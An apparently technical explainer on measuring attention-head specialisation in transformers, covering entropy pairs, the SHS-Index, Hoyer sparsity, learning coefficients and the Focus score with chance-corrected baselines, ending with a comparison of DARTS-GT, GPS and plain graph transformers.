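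The Gini coefficient, which comes from the study of incomes, has a maximum of 1 − 1/n for n values, or 0.75 for four heads and 0.97 for 32. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) use it to measure how unequal the attention weights are within each head. They preferred it to entropy because it lies between 0 and 1, though dividing entropy by its maximum, ln n, would put it on the same scale. They combine the coefficient with a gradient-based score for how much the head influences the prediction. Using either score alone gave worse explanations, which fits the earlier finding that concentrated attention is a poor guide to importance.

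Entropy gives more weight to small deviations than the effective number in the table does. People also use e raised to the power of the entropy as an effective number, and the two versions can differ widely. If one head has a deviation of 0.3 and 31 others have 0.01 each, the formula in the table gives about 4 effective heads, while the entropy version gives about 11. Real deviations are rarely exactly zero, so a paper that reports an effective number needs to specify which version it used.

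In the last row of the second table, a single negative deviation nearly cancels the positive ones, so T is only 0.1 and every measure that divides by T breaks down. The coefficient of variation is seven times its normal maximum, the Gini coefficient is far above 1, the effective number of heads is about 1/40, and the entropy formula requires the logarithm of a negative number. If the deviations cancelled exactly, the first two would require dividing by zero. Hoyer sparsity still works because it uses absolute values, but it treats harmful and helpful heads alike.

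One reasonable repair is to take absolute values of all the deviations, which gives 1.98 effective heads in this example and measures how many heads affect the loss. The other is to set negative deviations to zero, which gives 1 effective head and measures how many heads help. Melander and colleagues do something similar to the second when they separate positive from negative contributions before analysing them. The two results differ by a factor of about two, so anyone reporting the number has to state which repair they used.

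The fourth row shows a weakness of all the alternatives. They divide by the total, which discards its size, so a deviation of 0.01 in a model whose other heads do nothing gives the same result as a deviation of 1. When no head matters much, tiny accidental differences determine the result and the model can appear highly concentrated, whereas the standard deviation stays small. The best summary is probably the effective number of heads, calculated from the positive deviations, together with the total positive deviation and the total negative deviation. This takes three numbers instead of one, but it separates the quantities that Specialization combines. It still has the limits of the deviations themselves, including their tendency to miss heads that compensate for one another.

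### Measuring where heads attend

These statistics describe how much heads matter, while other measures describe what each head does, usually by examining where it attends. Most of the recent work is on vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch roughly as a graph transformer treats a node.

One approach uses a pair of entropies. The first is the entropy of each head's attention, averaged over the heads. The second is the entropy of the heads' average attention. Dividing both by the maximum possible entropy puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two heads and four patches:

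| Attention of the two heads | Average entropy per head | Entropy of average attention |
|---|---|---|
| Both spread evenly over all four patches | 1 | 1 |
| Both spread evenly over patches 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One on patches 1 and 2, the other on patches 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The heads divide the image between them only in the last case, and neither entropy alone is enough to identify it. The useful measure is the gap between the two entropies, which is zero when all the heads attend to the same places and grows as their attention diverges.

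In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) used this pair to check whether they had made heads more specialised. They started from DINOv2, a method that trains a vision model without labels by having a "student" network imitate a "teacher". They added two training losses based on a random box in each image. In the first, the teacher receives only the contents of the box, while the student receives the whole image but uses only the five heads that attend most to the box. In the second, the teacher receives the image with the box blanked out, and the student uses the heads that attend most to the area outside the box.

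The average entropy per head fell from 0.884 to 0.749, while the entropy of the average attention barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.917. The gap between the two therefore rose from 0.042 to 0.167. The largest possible gap with 16 heads and 196 patches is about 0.53, so the heads still overlapped a good deal. In the original model, most heads concentrated on the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the subject.

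The new model scored 67.3 on a standard test of separating objects from their background, compared with 63.7 for the original. It was less accurate at image classification, scoring 80.3% compared with 81.7% when a simple nearest-neighbour method used the models' outputs. Whether the more specialised model is better therefore depends on the task, which complicates comparing the two at matched accuracy.

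An entropy pair shows whether heads attend to different places, but not how those places relate to the patch being updated. A head that always attends to an adjacent patch and a head that always attends to one on the far side of the image both have zero entropy. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) therefore combines entropy with the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, measured as a fraction of the image's diagonal. On a graph, the number of links separating two nodes could serve as the distance.

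They also trained the same small vision transformer in several ways and recorded the shortest average distance among its heads. This was always at least 0.210 without CutMix, a technique that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and never more than 0.024 with it. The architecture and the optimiser were identical, so the training recipe alone made a roughly ninefold difference, which someone comparing architectures could easily have mistaken for an effect of the architecture.

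A head's entropy also depends on how it is defined. Santiago Toledo and Martínez calculate it separately for each patch's outgoing attention and then average, so a head whose patches attend only to themselves scores 0. An entropy based on the total attention each patch receives would be at its maximum for the same head. Sparse attention also limits how high entropy can be, so a sparse model will look more selective than a dense one whatever its heads have learned. In a molecule with 23 atoms, for example, an atom with three neighbours can spread its attention over only three nodes, so its entropy is at most 0.35 of the maximum for dense attention.

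### Separating objects from backgrounds

The SHS-Index goes a step further and scores heads against something a person would recognise. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, noticed that some heads in vision transformers attend mainly to objects and others mainly to the background. They calculate the index as follows:

1. Use human-drawn outlines to label each patch of an image as foreground or background.
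2. For one head, add up the attention that each patch receives from all the others.
3. Find the probability that a randomly chosen foreground patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen background patch, counting ties as half. This is the area under the ROC curve.
4. If the result is below 0.5, subtract it from 1, so that a head that prefers the background scores as highly as one that prefers objects.
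5. Average over all images, layers and heads.

For example, if two foreground patches receive 3 and 1 units of attention and two background patches receive 2 and 0.5, the foreground patch receives more attention in three of the four possible foreground-background pairs, so the head scores 0.75.

He and colleagues trained two 32-layer models in the same way except for their attention. One used full attention, in which every patch can attend to every other. In 28 layers of the other, patches could attend only within their own chunk of the image. The index was 0.606 for the full-attention model and 0.577 for the chunked one. Letting the windows slide across chunk boundaries raised the chunked model's index to 0.588, and reordering the patches so that each window covered a coherent region raised it to 0.600. Among 16 publicly available encoders, the 11 with full attention averaged about 0.631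 and the 5 with chunked attention averaged 0.585, with no overlap between the groups. The public encoders also differ in data and training, so the controlled pair is better evidence that the attention pattern causes the difference.

Part of the gap between 0.606 and 0.577 may come from the constraint that chunking places on attention, rather than from what the heads have learned. Each patch distributes a total of one unit of attention, and in a chunked layer all of it stays inside the chunk, so the average attention received per patch is exactly 1 in every chunk. If one chunk lies wholly inside a dog and another wholly inside the lawn, a full-attention head can give the dog more attention on average than the lawn, but a chunked head cannot.

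The chance level is also above 0.5, because step 4 turns every deviation from 0.5 into a positive one. With 50 foreground patches, 146 background patches and random attention, the expected score is about 0.54. It could be higher in practice, since a head that always favours the centre of the image would separate many objects from their backgrounds without responding to the objects. Scoring each head's attention on one image against the object outlines from another would give a more realistic baseline. He and colleagues report that individual heads kept the same preference across all the images they analysed. This is evidence of a stable role, but a head that always favours the centre could show the same consistency.

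Across the model variants trained in the study, the SHS-Index correlated strongly with average performance on 22 benchmarks (r = 0.858, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). That makes it useful to people designing attention patterns. But because models with more specialised heads also tended to perform better, the index alone cannot show that one design is more interpretable than another of equal ability. The same method could work on molecules if chemists labelled the atoms in known toxic groups, but the result would depend on those labels.

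### Comparing heads with random groups

Melander and colleagues reached an apparently contrary conclusion about ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each internal dimension of the attention layers contributed to the model's top answer. This method adds up the output's sensitivity to a component as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real image. They then summed the contributions within each head and calculated the Hoyer sparsity of the 12 totals in each layer.

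For comparison, Melander and colleagues also sorted the same dimensions into random groups and calculated the sparsity of those groups. The real heads scored only slightly higher, and the difference was well within the variation between images. The individual dimensions were much more unequal, with a sparsity that sometimes exceeded 0.5. Relatively few dimensions therefore made most of the contribution, but they were scattered across the heads. The researchers concluded that heads are "minimally specialized".

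Without the random groups, inequality between dimensions could easily look like specialisation of heads. In the extreme case where only one dimension contributes, only the group containing it contributes, so Hoyer sparsity is 1 for the real heads and for any random grouping.

The test has limits. It can miss a real difference that is consistent across images but smaller than the variation between them, so comparing real and random groups image by image would be more sensitive. The test also compares heads only within a layer, whereas Specialization compares all the heads in a model. Finally, removing an entire attention layer from ViT-B lowered performance by only about 10%, which leaves little room for differences between individual heads.

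The same control would work for the Specialization score. An experimenter could take the head outputs in each layer before the layer mixes them, divide their dimensions into random groups the size of a head, then remove one group at a time and calculate the standard deviation of the changes in loss. If the real heads scored no higher than the random groups, the score would reflect how unevenly the layer's dimensions matter, not how they are divided into heads.

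These findings are compatible because the two metrics measure different properties. Suppose six heads attend to the object in every image, six attend to the background, and all 12 contribute equally to the answer. The SHS-Index would be at its maximum, because every head has a clear preference. Hoyer sparsity would be zero, because no head contributes more than another. "Minimally specialized" is therefore too broad a conclusion from Hoyer sparsity alone. Hoyer sparsity could detect heads that contribute only to certain kinds of image, since few heads would be active on any one image, but it would miss a fixed division of labour like the one in this example.

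The effect sizes are also consistent. An SHS-Index of 0.606 is a weak preference on average, and Nozawa and colleagues had to add special training losses to make DINOv2's heads spread out. Both measures describe attention, which can differ between heads that affect the output in much the same way, and the models also differ. These results therefore don't establish whether heads in a graph transformer are specialised.

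### Following heads through training

The refined local learning coefficient can follow each head as it develops, whereas the measures so far describe a finished network. Roughly, it measures how precisely a head's weights have to be set for the model to perform as well as it does. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it from a measure of whole-network complexity.

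To define it, hold the rest of the network fixed and consider all the settings of the head's weights, near the trained ones, that change the loss by less than some small amount t. These settings occupy a certain volume. Halving t shrinks the volume, and the coefficient λ describes how quickly:

λ = −log₂ [ volume(t/2) / volume(t) ], as t approaches zero

Suppose a head has a single weight, and moving it a distance w from its trained value raises the loss by w². The allowed range is then proportional to √t, so halving t shrinks the range to 71% and λ is 0.5. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, it is flatter near the trained value, so the range shrinks only to 84% and λ is 0.25. If the weight has no effect, the range does not shrink and λ is zero. A higher λ means that the head's weights contain more information that the model needs.

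A real head has too many weights for the volume to be calculated, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient. They repeatedly nudge the head's weights at random, favouring low loss and staying close to the trained values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. They can calculate the loss on the model's ordinary training data or on one kind of data, such as code.

They tested the method on small language models with two attention layers and nothing between them. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training, then diverged. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape recovered the types of head the researchers had identified from behaviour, such as heads that attend to the previous token. By the end of training, coefficients were high for heads that had memorised many common phrases and low for heads with simple functions, including "induction" heads, which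 continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

Changing the data revealed finer differences. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn and found that the examples on which performance fell most without the head with the higher code coefficient contained more punctuation and special characters. The specialization measure could not have shown this because it captures only how unequal the heads' effects are, not which kinds of input those effects depend on.

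*Specialization of softmax attention heads* predicts a similar progression in a simplified model. All the heads first learn the average of the signal together, and only later diverge to learn its other features. The delay before they diverge grows with the logarithm of the number of data dimensions. In one simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the heads began learning the average at about time 1 and separated at about time 10. If real models behave the same way, two architectures trained for the same number of steps may be at different stages, and a comparison of their heads could reflect how far each has progressed.

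The justification for estimating the refined coefficient assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true values for transformers, so Wang and colleagues trust how the estimates rank heads more than the estimates themselves. They also say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing the whole curves. Applying the method to a published model therefore requires copies saved during training, which many developers do not release.

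*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), later work from some of the same school, replaces the single coefficient with a profile for each head. It uses "susceptibilities", each of which measures how a quantity calculated for one head covaries with the loss on one prediction, relative to the overall loss, as the model's weights fluctuate. These form a table with a row for each prediction and a column for each head, and a standard matrix decomposition then matches patterns in the text with groups of heads. In a 3-million-parameter model, it matched repeated sequences with the induction heads and the heads that support them. So far, the method is established only in very small language models.

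## Measuring whether important heads agree on the same nodes

Chakraborty and Minary's second measure, the Focus score, compares the nodes that the most important heads favour. It is meant to complement the Specialization score, which uses only the sizes of the head deviations and so doesn't show which part of the input the heads respond to.

### Calculating the score

The Focus score uses Jaccard similarity, the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two of four distinct nodes, so their similarity is 0.5. Jaccard similarity ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

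For one graph, the calculation is as follows:

1. Rank the heads from all layers by head deviation and keep the k heads with the most positive values. The default for k is 5.
2. For each of these heads, add up the attention that each node receives from all the nodes. This total is the node's incoming attention.
3. Keep the 10% of nodes with the most incoming attention under that head.
4. Calculate the Jaccard similarity for every pair of heads. Five heads make ten pairs.
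5. Average the results.

As with Specialization, a model's score on a dataset is the median over the test graphs.

Chakraborty and Minary work through one molecule from MolHIV that has 17 nodes, using the top four heads instead of five. Ten percent of 17 is 1.7, which rounds down to one node per head. The similarity of two heads is therefore 1 if they have the same top node and 0 otherwise. Four heads make six pairs, so Focus is the share of the six that have the same top node.

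| Model | Top node of each head | Matching pairs | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS-GT (their own), sparse | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 2 | 0.333 |
| GPS, sparse | 9, 9, 9, 14 | 3 | 0.5 |
| GPS, dense | 10, 10, 7, 11 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Plain graph transformer, sparse | 14, 14, 8, 5 | 1 | 0.167 |

### How the settings affect it

On a graph this small, Focus can take only five values: 0, 0.167, 0.333, 0.5 and 1. A score of 0.667 is impossible because four heads cannot form exactly four matching pairs. Dropping one head can also change the score a great deal. For GPS with sparse attention, using only the top three heads would raise the score from 0.5 to 1 if the fourth-ranked head were the one that favours node 14, but lower it to 0.333 if it were one of the other three.

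The fraction of nodes kept matters just as much. Suppose one head's nodes, in order of incoming attention, are 5, 8 and 2, and another head's are 8, 5 and 3. Their Jaccard similarity is 0 if we keep one node from each, 1 if we keep two and 0.5 if we keep three. At 10%, we keep one node per head for a molecule with 19 atoms and two for a molecule with 20, so adding an atom can change the score even if the heads behave the same way. For molecules with fewer than ten atoms, 10% rounds down to zero, so the program needs a special rule. Rounding matters much less for the peptide datasets, because their graphs average 151 nodes and each head has about 15 top nodes.

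The same k also covers a different share of the heads in different models. Five heads are more than half of the eight in Chakraborty and Minary's Peptides-Struct model, but less than a sixth of the 32 in their MolHIV model. In the smaller model, the five most important heads will often include some that hardly matter.

Focus ranks heads by their deviations but then ignores how large those deviations are. With dense attention, the most important GPS head on the 17-node molecule had a deviation of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which could be a rounding error in the loss. The score of 0.167 therefore describes agreement among four heads whose removal had almost no effect. One remedy is to leave out heads whose deviations fall below some threshold. Another is to weight each pair of heads by the product of their deviations, so that agreement between important heads counts for more.

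### The chance level

Two heads will sometimes have the same top nodes by accident. To estimate how often, suppose that each head's set is a random share r of a graph's n nodes. On average, the two sets have r²n nodes in common, and their union contains 2rn − r²n. Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate chance level:

c = r / (2 − r)

At 10%, this is 0.1/1.9, or 0.053. At 20%, it is 0.111, so keeping more nodes raises Focus even if the heads have learned nothing.

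The formula is less accurate for small graphs, where the sets contain only one or two nodes. The exact averages are easy to calculate:

| Nodes in graph | Nodes kept per head | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 17 | 1 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.068 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.054 |
| 151 | 15 | 0.054 |

To correct for chance, subtract the chance level from the score and divide by the largest difference possible:

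corrected Focus = (J − c) / (1 − c)

Here J is the average Jaccard similarity. The corrected score is 1 when heads agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as much as random sets would, and negative when they agree less. For the 17-node molecule, scores of 0.167, 0.333 and 0.5 become 0.11, 0.29 and 0.47. The correction can also change which of two scores is higher when they use different percentages of nodes. A score of 0.10 with 10% of nodes becomes 0.050, while 0.15 with 20% becomes 0.044.

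Subtracting an average does not show whether a difference could be luck. If the top node of each of four heads were random among 17 nodes, at least one pair would match 32% of the time, so a Focus of 0.167 on one such molecule is weak evidence of agreement. A score of 0.333 or more would occur only about 2% of the time. On the 209-node peptide discussed earlier, the three models scored 0.036, 0.059 and 0.064 with three heads each. Random sets would average 0.051, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so none of the three shows clear agreement or disagreement.

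Dataset scores are medians, so they should be compared with the median from random sets rather than the average. In the 17-node example, random heads have an average Focus of 0.059 but a median of 0, because most of the time no pair matches. The median from random sets is easiest to find by simulation.

### Why sparse attention complicates the score

Focus is much higher with sparse attention than with dense attention. For GPS on MolHIV, Chakraborty and Minary report a median focus of 0.573 with sparse attention and 0.111 with dense. Much of this gap may come from how the score treats sparse attention.

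The formula for sparse attention defines a node's incoming attention as the sum of the weights on the links that arrive at it. As printed, this gives every node the same total, because softmax scales those weights to sum to one. In the three-node chain A–B–C, A and C each have one incoming link, from B, with a weight of 1. B has incoming links from A and C, whose weights also sum to 1. All three nodes tie, so the ranking depends on how the program breaks ties.

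A fixed rule, such as putting the lowest-numbered node first, would give every head the same top nodes and every molecule a Focus of 1. The sparse models scored below 1 on the 17-node molecule, so something else must have determined the ranking. It could have been rounding error, since a computer's sum of several weights often differs from 1 in the seventh decimal place. In that case the sparse scores would mean very little. More likely, the program added up weights by *sending* node, as the formula for dense attention does. That sum measures how much a node's neighbours draw on it. Chakraborty and Minary have released their code, so anyone who relies on the sparse scores can check which sum it computes.

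Adding up weights by sending node gives a meaningful ranking, but it favours well-connected nodes. In the chain A–B–C, B receives 2 units of attention whatever the head has learned, because A and C have no other neighbour. A and C share B's one unit. Every head therefore ranks B first, and Focus is 1 even for an untrained network.

Butane, whose four carbons form the chain A–B–C–D, shows how this changes the chance level. B receives 1 unit from A plus part of C's unit, and C receives 1 unit from D plus part of B's. A and D can each receive at most 1 unit, so the top node is always B or C, and two heads with random weights will match half the time instead of a quarter of the time. If we keep one node per head, chance alone gives a Focus of 0.5 on butane, but correcting with c = 0.25 would turn it into an apparent agreement of 0.33.

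The results for the 17-node molecule fit this explanation. Across the three models with sparse attention, which were trained separately, 8 of the 12 top nodes were node 9 or node 14. Neither was a top node for the model with dense attention. These two atoms may simply have more neighbours than most, or they may be chemically important, but one molecule is not enough to tell which.

Dense attention is less subject to this bias because every node can attend to every other. El and colleagues found that when all nodes could attend to each other, the attention pattern did not tend to correlate with the links of the input graph. Comparing the Focus of a sparse model with that of a dense one is therefore unreliable unless each has its own baseline.

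### A baseline that would settle it

The best baseline is to calculate Focus from random attention scores on the same graph:

1. Keep the graph and the rules about which nodes can attend to which.
2. For each of the k heads, shuffle its attention scores among the pairs of nodes that the rules allow. Do this before applying softmax.
3. Apply softmax, find each shuffled head's top nodes and calculate Focus in the usual way.
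4. Repeat this many times. The average is the chance level for that graph, and the spread shows how far luck alone can move the score.

Shuffling a head's own scores is better than generating new ones because the result depends on how much the scores vary. If the scores are nearly equal, each node splits its attention almost evenly among its neighbours, and the links largely determine which nodes rank highest. If the scores vary widely, the heads can differ more. Shuffling preserves this variation and removes only the connection between scores and particular nodes.

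A second baseline would replace the top k heads with randomly chosen heads from the same trained model, preferably from the same layers. The first baseline tests whether trained heads agree more than the graph's structure alone would explain, and the second tests whether the important heads agree more than the others do. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if all its heads, important or not, attended to the same few nodes.

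Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyAttn*, found this kind of general agreement in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it a text of about 8,000 tokens, took the 1,024 tokens that one head attended to most and added up how much attention a second head gave to them. A random set of that size would capture about 13% of the second head's attention on average. The overlap was very high in every layer except the first. They concluded that heads differ much more in how widely they spread their attention than in which tokens they attend to most.

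They then used this similarity to speed the model up. All 32 heads in a layer used a single ranking, calculated from their average, to select which blocks of text to attend to, though each head kept a different number of blocks. The model scored 90.2 on a test of long-text skills, compared with 89.5 for full attention. The heads evidently did not need separate rankings, at least for choosing among large blocks of text. If graph transformers behave similarly, we may learn little from high Focus about the heads that matter most for a particular prediction.

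### Other measures of agreement

Jaccard similarity ignores order and treats all the top nodes as equally important. On the 209-node peptide, one GPS head gave about 17.9 units of attention to node 191 and 2.2 to the next-highest node. If attention were spread evenly, every node would get 1 unit. Focus still counts node 191 the same as the twentieth node on the list.

Researchers who compare explanation methods have developed several alternatives. These methods usually score each input feature by its importance to a prediction, much as a head assigns attention to each node. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two such explanations. Of the 25, 21 mentioned different top features, 18 a different order among them, and 19 a different direction of effect. The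 researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. For sets of equal size, it contains the same information as Jaccard similarity, but the numbers are larger. If two heads share half their top nodes, feature agreement is 0.5 and Jaccard similarity is 0.33. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists.

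Spearman correlation, another of the six, compares how two heads rank all the features, here the nodes. It needs no arbitrary cut-off, but it weights the order of the least important nodes as heavily as that of the most important. On a graph of 151 nodes, two heads could agree about the 15 nodes that receive most of the attention and still have a correlation near zero because they rank the other 136 differently.

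Rank-biased overlap deals with this by giving the top of the list more weight. According to *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025), Webber and colleagues proposed it in 2010. It compares the first items of the two lists, then the first two, then the first three, and so on:

RBO = Σ (1 − p) × p^(d−1) × A_d

A_d is the share of the first d items that the two lists have in common. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p concentrates the weight on the first few items. *Average overlap* is a simpler version that weights all depths equally. *Extracting Backbones in Weighted Modular Complex Networks* (2020) applies RBO to network nodes ranked by the total weight of their links, which is similar to ranking them by incoming attention.

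The next table compares two pairs of heads, using the top three nodes of each.

| Measure | 5, 8, 2 and 5, 8, 3 | 5, 8, 2 and 3, 5, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average overlap | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| RBO with p = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

The heads in the first pair agree on the two most important nodes, while the heads in the second pair disagree about the first node. Only the last three measures detect this difference. The RBO values stop at the third node, so they cannot exceed 0.875. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which compares the sources that AI search tools cite from one run to the next, uses this cautious version because any further overlap could only raise the score.

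RBO can also compare lists that contain different items, which *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) identifies as RBO's advantage over ordinary rank correlations. Heads on the same graph rank the same nodes, so this advantage matters only if someone has saved just the top of each list. Ties matter more, because the sparse formula as printed would produce only ties.

Shared attention mass, the measure from *ProxyAttn*, reflects how much attention nodes receive as well as their order. Suppose two heads each give 90% of their attention to node 5, but one ranks node 8 second and the other ranks node 3 second. The Jaccard similarity of their top two nodes is only 0.33, but the first head's top two nodes capture at least 90% of the second head's attention. This measure suits heads better than explanation methods because attention weights have the same scale in every head. By contrast,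 24 of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought that importance values from different explanation methods were not directly comparable. The result can depend on which head supplies the top nodes, so it makes sense to calculate it both ways and average the two values.

All of these measures need to be compared with a chance level. With p = 0.9, random rankings have an RBO of about 0.07 on a graph of 151 nodes and 0.32 on a graph of 17. Chance agreement also affects some of the results that Krishna and colleagues report. They applied six explanation methods to a network that predicts criminal reoffending from seven features and compared each method's top five. Feature agreement was higher than rank agreement, but any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. Random rankings would average 0.71 for feature agreement and 0.14 for rank agreement.

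Their other results are harder to attribute to chance. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations on multiple inputs, meaning the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. Agreement also seemed to depend on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions of an image, had a feature agreement of 0.95, while two methods that score single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. These figures come from different methods, so feature size may not be the only cause of the difference.

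The same problem occurs with molecules. A nitro group is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens. If one head's top node is the first oxygen and another's is the second, their Jaccard similarity is zero, although a chemist would say that both point to the nitro group. Grouping atoms into recognised chemical units before calculating Focus would fix this, but the result would then depend on how someone defines the groups.

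### Attended nodes and important nodes

Even a well-calibrated Focus score would measure only whether important heads attend to the same nodes, not whether those nodes affect the prediction. A node can receive a large attention weight and still contribute almost nothing if its value is near zero.

After one layer of attention, the vector for atom 9 also contains information from other atoms, and after several layers it may contain information from the whole molecule. In Chakraborty and Minary's model, this mixing starts earlier, because a message-passing step combines each atom's information with its neighbours' before the first layer computes its keys and values. Two heads in different layers that both attend to atom 9 may therefore be using quite different information.

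An experimenter could test directly whether the top nodes matter to the prediction by replacing their features with average values and comparing the change in loss with the change from doing the same to an equal number of other nodes. On molecules, the comparison nodes should have about as many neighbours as the top nodes, since altering a well-connected atom probably disturbs the network more. If the top nodes mattered no more than the others, high Focus would describe the attention but have little bearing on the prediction.

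### Agreement and correctness

Agreement between heads is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because the heads of one model learn together from the same data and can all pick up the same accidental pattern. If most of the toxic molecules in a training set came from one laboratory and contained a harmless chlorine atom, every important head might attend to the chlorine. Focus would then be high, and a toxicologist who took it as a sign of reliability would be misled.

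Designers can also increase agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the explanations differ. It takes no position on whether the explanations are right and treats them as one of several signals for checking a model. A designer could similarly raise Focus by training heads to have the same top nodes, but the easiest solution might be for all of them to attend to one arbitrary atom. The score would then be perfect without the model being any easier to understand.

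A model with low Focus can also be easy to interpret. If a molecule is toxic only when it contains two particular groups, a network might use one head to detect each group. The heads would have no top nodes in common, so Focus would be zero, but a chemist could easily understand what each head does. Chakraborty and Minary allow for this when they say that low Focus with high Specialization suggests "complementary strategies", but their guidelines reserve the label "most interpretable" for models that score highly on both.

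There is some evidence that heads in graph transformers divide up work. Shin, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, studied a transformer that reads a graph as a sequence of tokens, one for each node and each link. They identified circuits (sets of components that produce a particular behaviour) for three tasks: classifying nodes by their number of links, detecting nodes that belong to rings, and predicting the shortest path between two nodes. Some heads specialised by task, and they became more sharply tuned when training shuffled the order of the nodes. This shows that heads which attend to different things can still have identifiable roles, although specialising by task is different from dividing up a single prediction.

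Focus may understate agreement because of how it selects heads. Heads that substitute for one another can have deviations near zero and drop out of the top k, even though they agree completely. The heads that remain are more likely to have no substitute. A model with many duplicate heads could therefore have lower Focus than its attention patterns suggest. Removing heads in pairs before ranking them would show how often this happens.

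## A published comparison of three graph transformers

Chakraborty and Minary introduced the Specialization and Focus scores in the same paper as a new architecture, DARTS-GT, and used them to compare DARTS-GT with two other graph transformers. According to their abstract, the architectures that DARTS-GT found "consistently produced more interpretable models than baselines".

### The three designs

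The designs differ mainly in where they put message passing between neighbouring nodes.

The *plain graph transformer* has no message passing. Each head computes its queries, keys and values from the same node vectors. With dense attention, the network gets most of its information about the links between nodes from positional encodings, which are extra numbers describing each node's place in the graph.

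*Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer* (Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues, 2022) introduced *GPS*, which runs message passing and attention in parallel on the same node vectors. Each layer adds the two outputs and passes the sum through a small two-layer network.

*DARTS-GT* puts message passing inside attention. In each layer, a message-passing operator first combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours. The heads compute their keys and values from the result, but their queries come from the original vectors. Most designs use the same operator in every layer, while DARTS-GT chooses one of three (GINE, GATv2 or GatedGCN) for each layer separately:

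1. Build a network in which every layer uses a weighted blend of all three operators, with equal weights at the start.
2. Alternate between two kinds of training step. One adjusts the network's ordinary weights, using 60% of the training graphs. The other adjusts the blends, using the remaining 40%.
3. In each layer, keep the operator with the largest weight and discard the other two.
4. Train a new network with the chosen operators from scratch, using all the training graphs.

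Blending the operators avoids having to train every combination separately. A network with eight layers has 6,561 possible combinations.

### The scores and the four-way reading

Chakraborty and Minary calculated the two scores on MolHIV, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, and on Peptides-Struct. The table gives the medians over the test graphs.

| Dataset | Model | Specialization | Focus |
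|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | Plain, sparse | 0.000634 | 0.533 |
| MolHIV | GPS, sparse | 0.000044 | 0.573 |
| MolHIV | GPS, dense | 0.000091 | 0.111 |
| MolHIV | DARTS-GT, sparse | 0.00124 | 0.555 |
| Peptides-Struct | Plain, dense | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Peptides-Struct | GPS, dense | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Peptides-Struct | DARTS-GT, dense | 0.044 | 0.129 |

They interpret the scores in pairs:

| | High Focus | Low Focus |
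|---|---|---|
| **High Specialization** | Most interpretable: a few heads dominate and agree on the important nodes | The important heads are easy to identify but attend to different nodes, which suggests complementary strategies |
| **Low Specialization** | Heads matter about equally but agree on the nodes, so the nodes are clear even though the heads' roles are not | Least interpretable: heads matter about equally and attend to different nodes |

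The paper gives no threshold between "low" and "high". It describes a Specialization of 0.003 on one MolHIV molecule as "clear", but 0.085 on a peptide as only "moderate". Since the two datasets use different losses, the labels make sense only for comparing models on the same dataset.

### How well the models are matched

Chakraborty and Minary propose the scores for comparing models at matched accuracy. The next table shows how similar the models in their own comparison were. Performance is the area under the ROC curve for MolHIV (higher is better) and the mean absolute error for Peptides-Struct (lower is better). The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

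| Dataset | Model | Performance | Layers | Heads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | Plain, sparse | 0.758 ± 0.009 | at least 15 | at least 60 | 452,000 |
| MolHIV | GPS, sparse | unknown | probably 10 | probably 40 | unknown |
| MolHIV | GPS, dense | 0.788 ± 0.010 | 10 | 40 | 559,000 |
| MolHIV | DARTS-GT, sparse | 0.777 ± 0.006 | 8 | 32 | 345,000 |
| Peptides-Struct | Plain, dense | 0.254 ± 0.002 | at least 3 | at least 12 | 430,000 |
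| Peptides-Struct | GPS, dense | 0.250 ± 0.0005 | 4 | 16 | 504,000 |
| Peptides-Struct | DARTS-GT, dense | 0.246 ± 0.0006 | 2 | 8 | 426,000 or 448,000 |

The depths given for the plain transformer are minimums, inferred from the labels of the heads the paper discusses and from the fact that the model has four heads per layer, like GPS. The last cell has two figures because two of the paper's tables disagree.

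The models are not matched on MolHIV. GPS with dense attention scores 0.030 higher than the plain transformer, a gap of about three times the standard deviation between runs, and DARTS-GT scores between the two.

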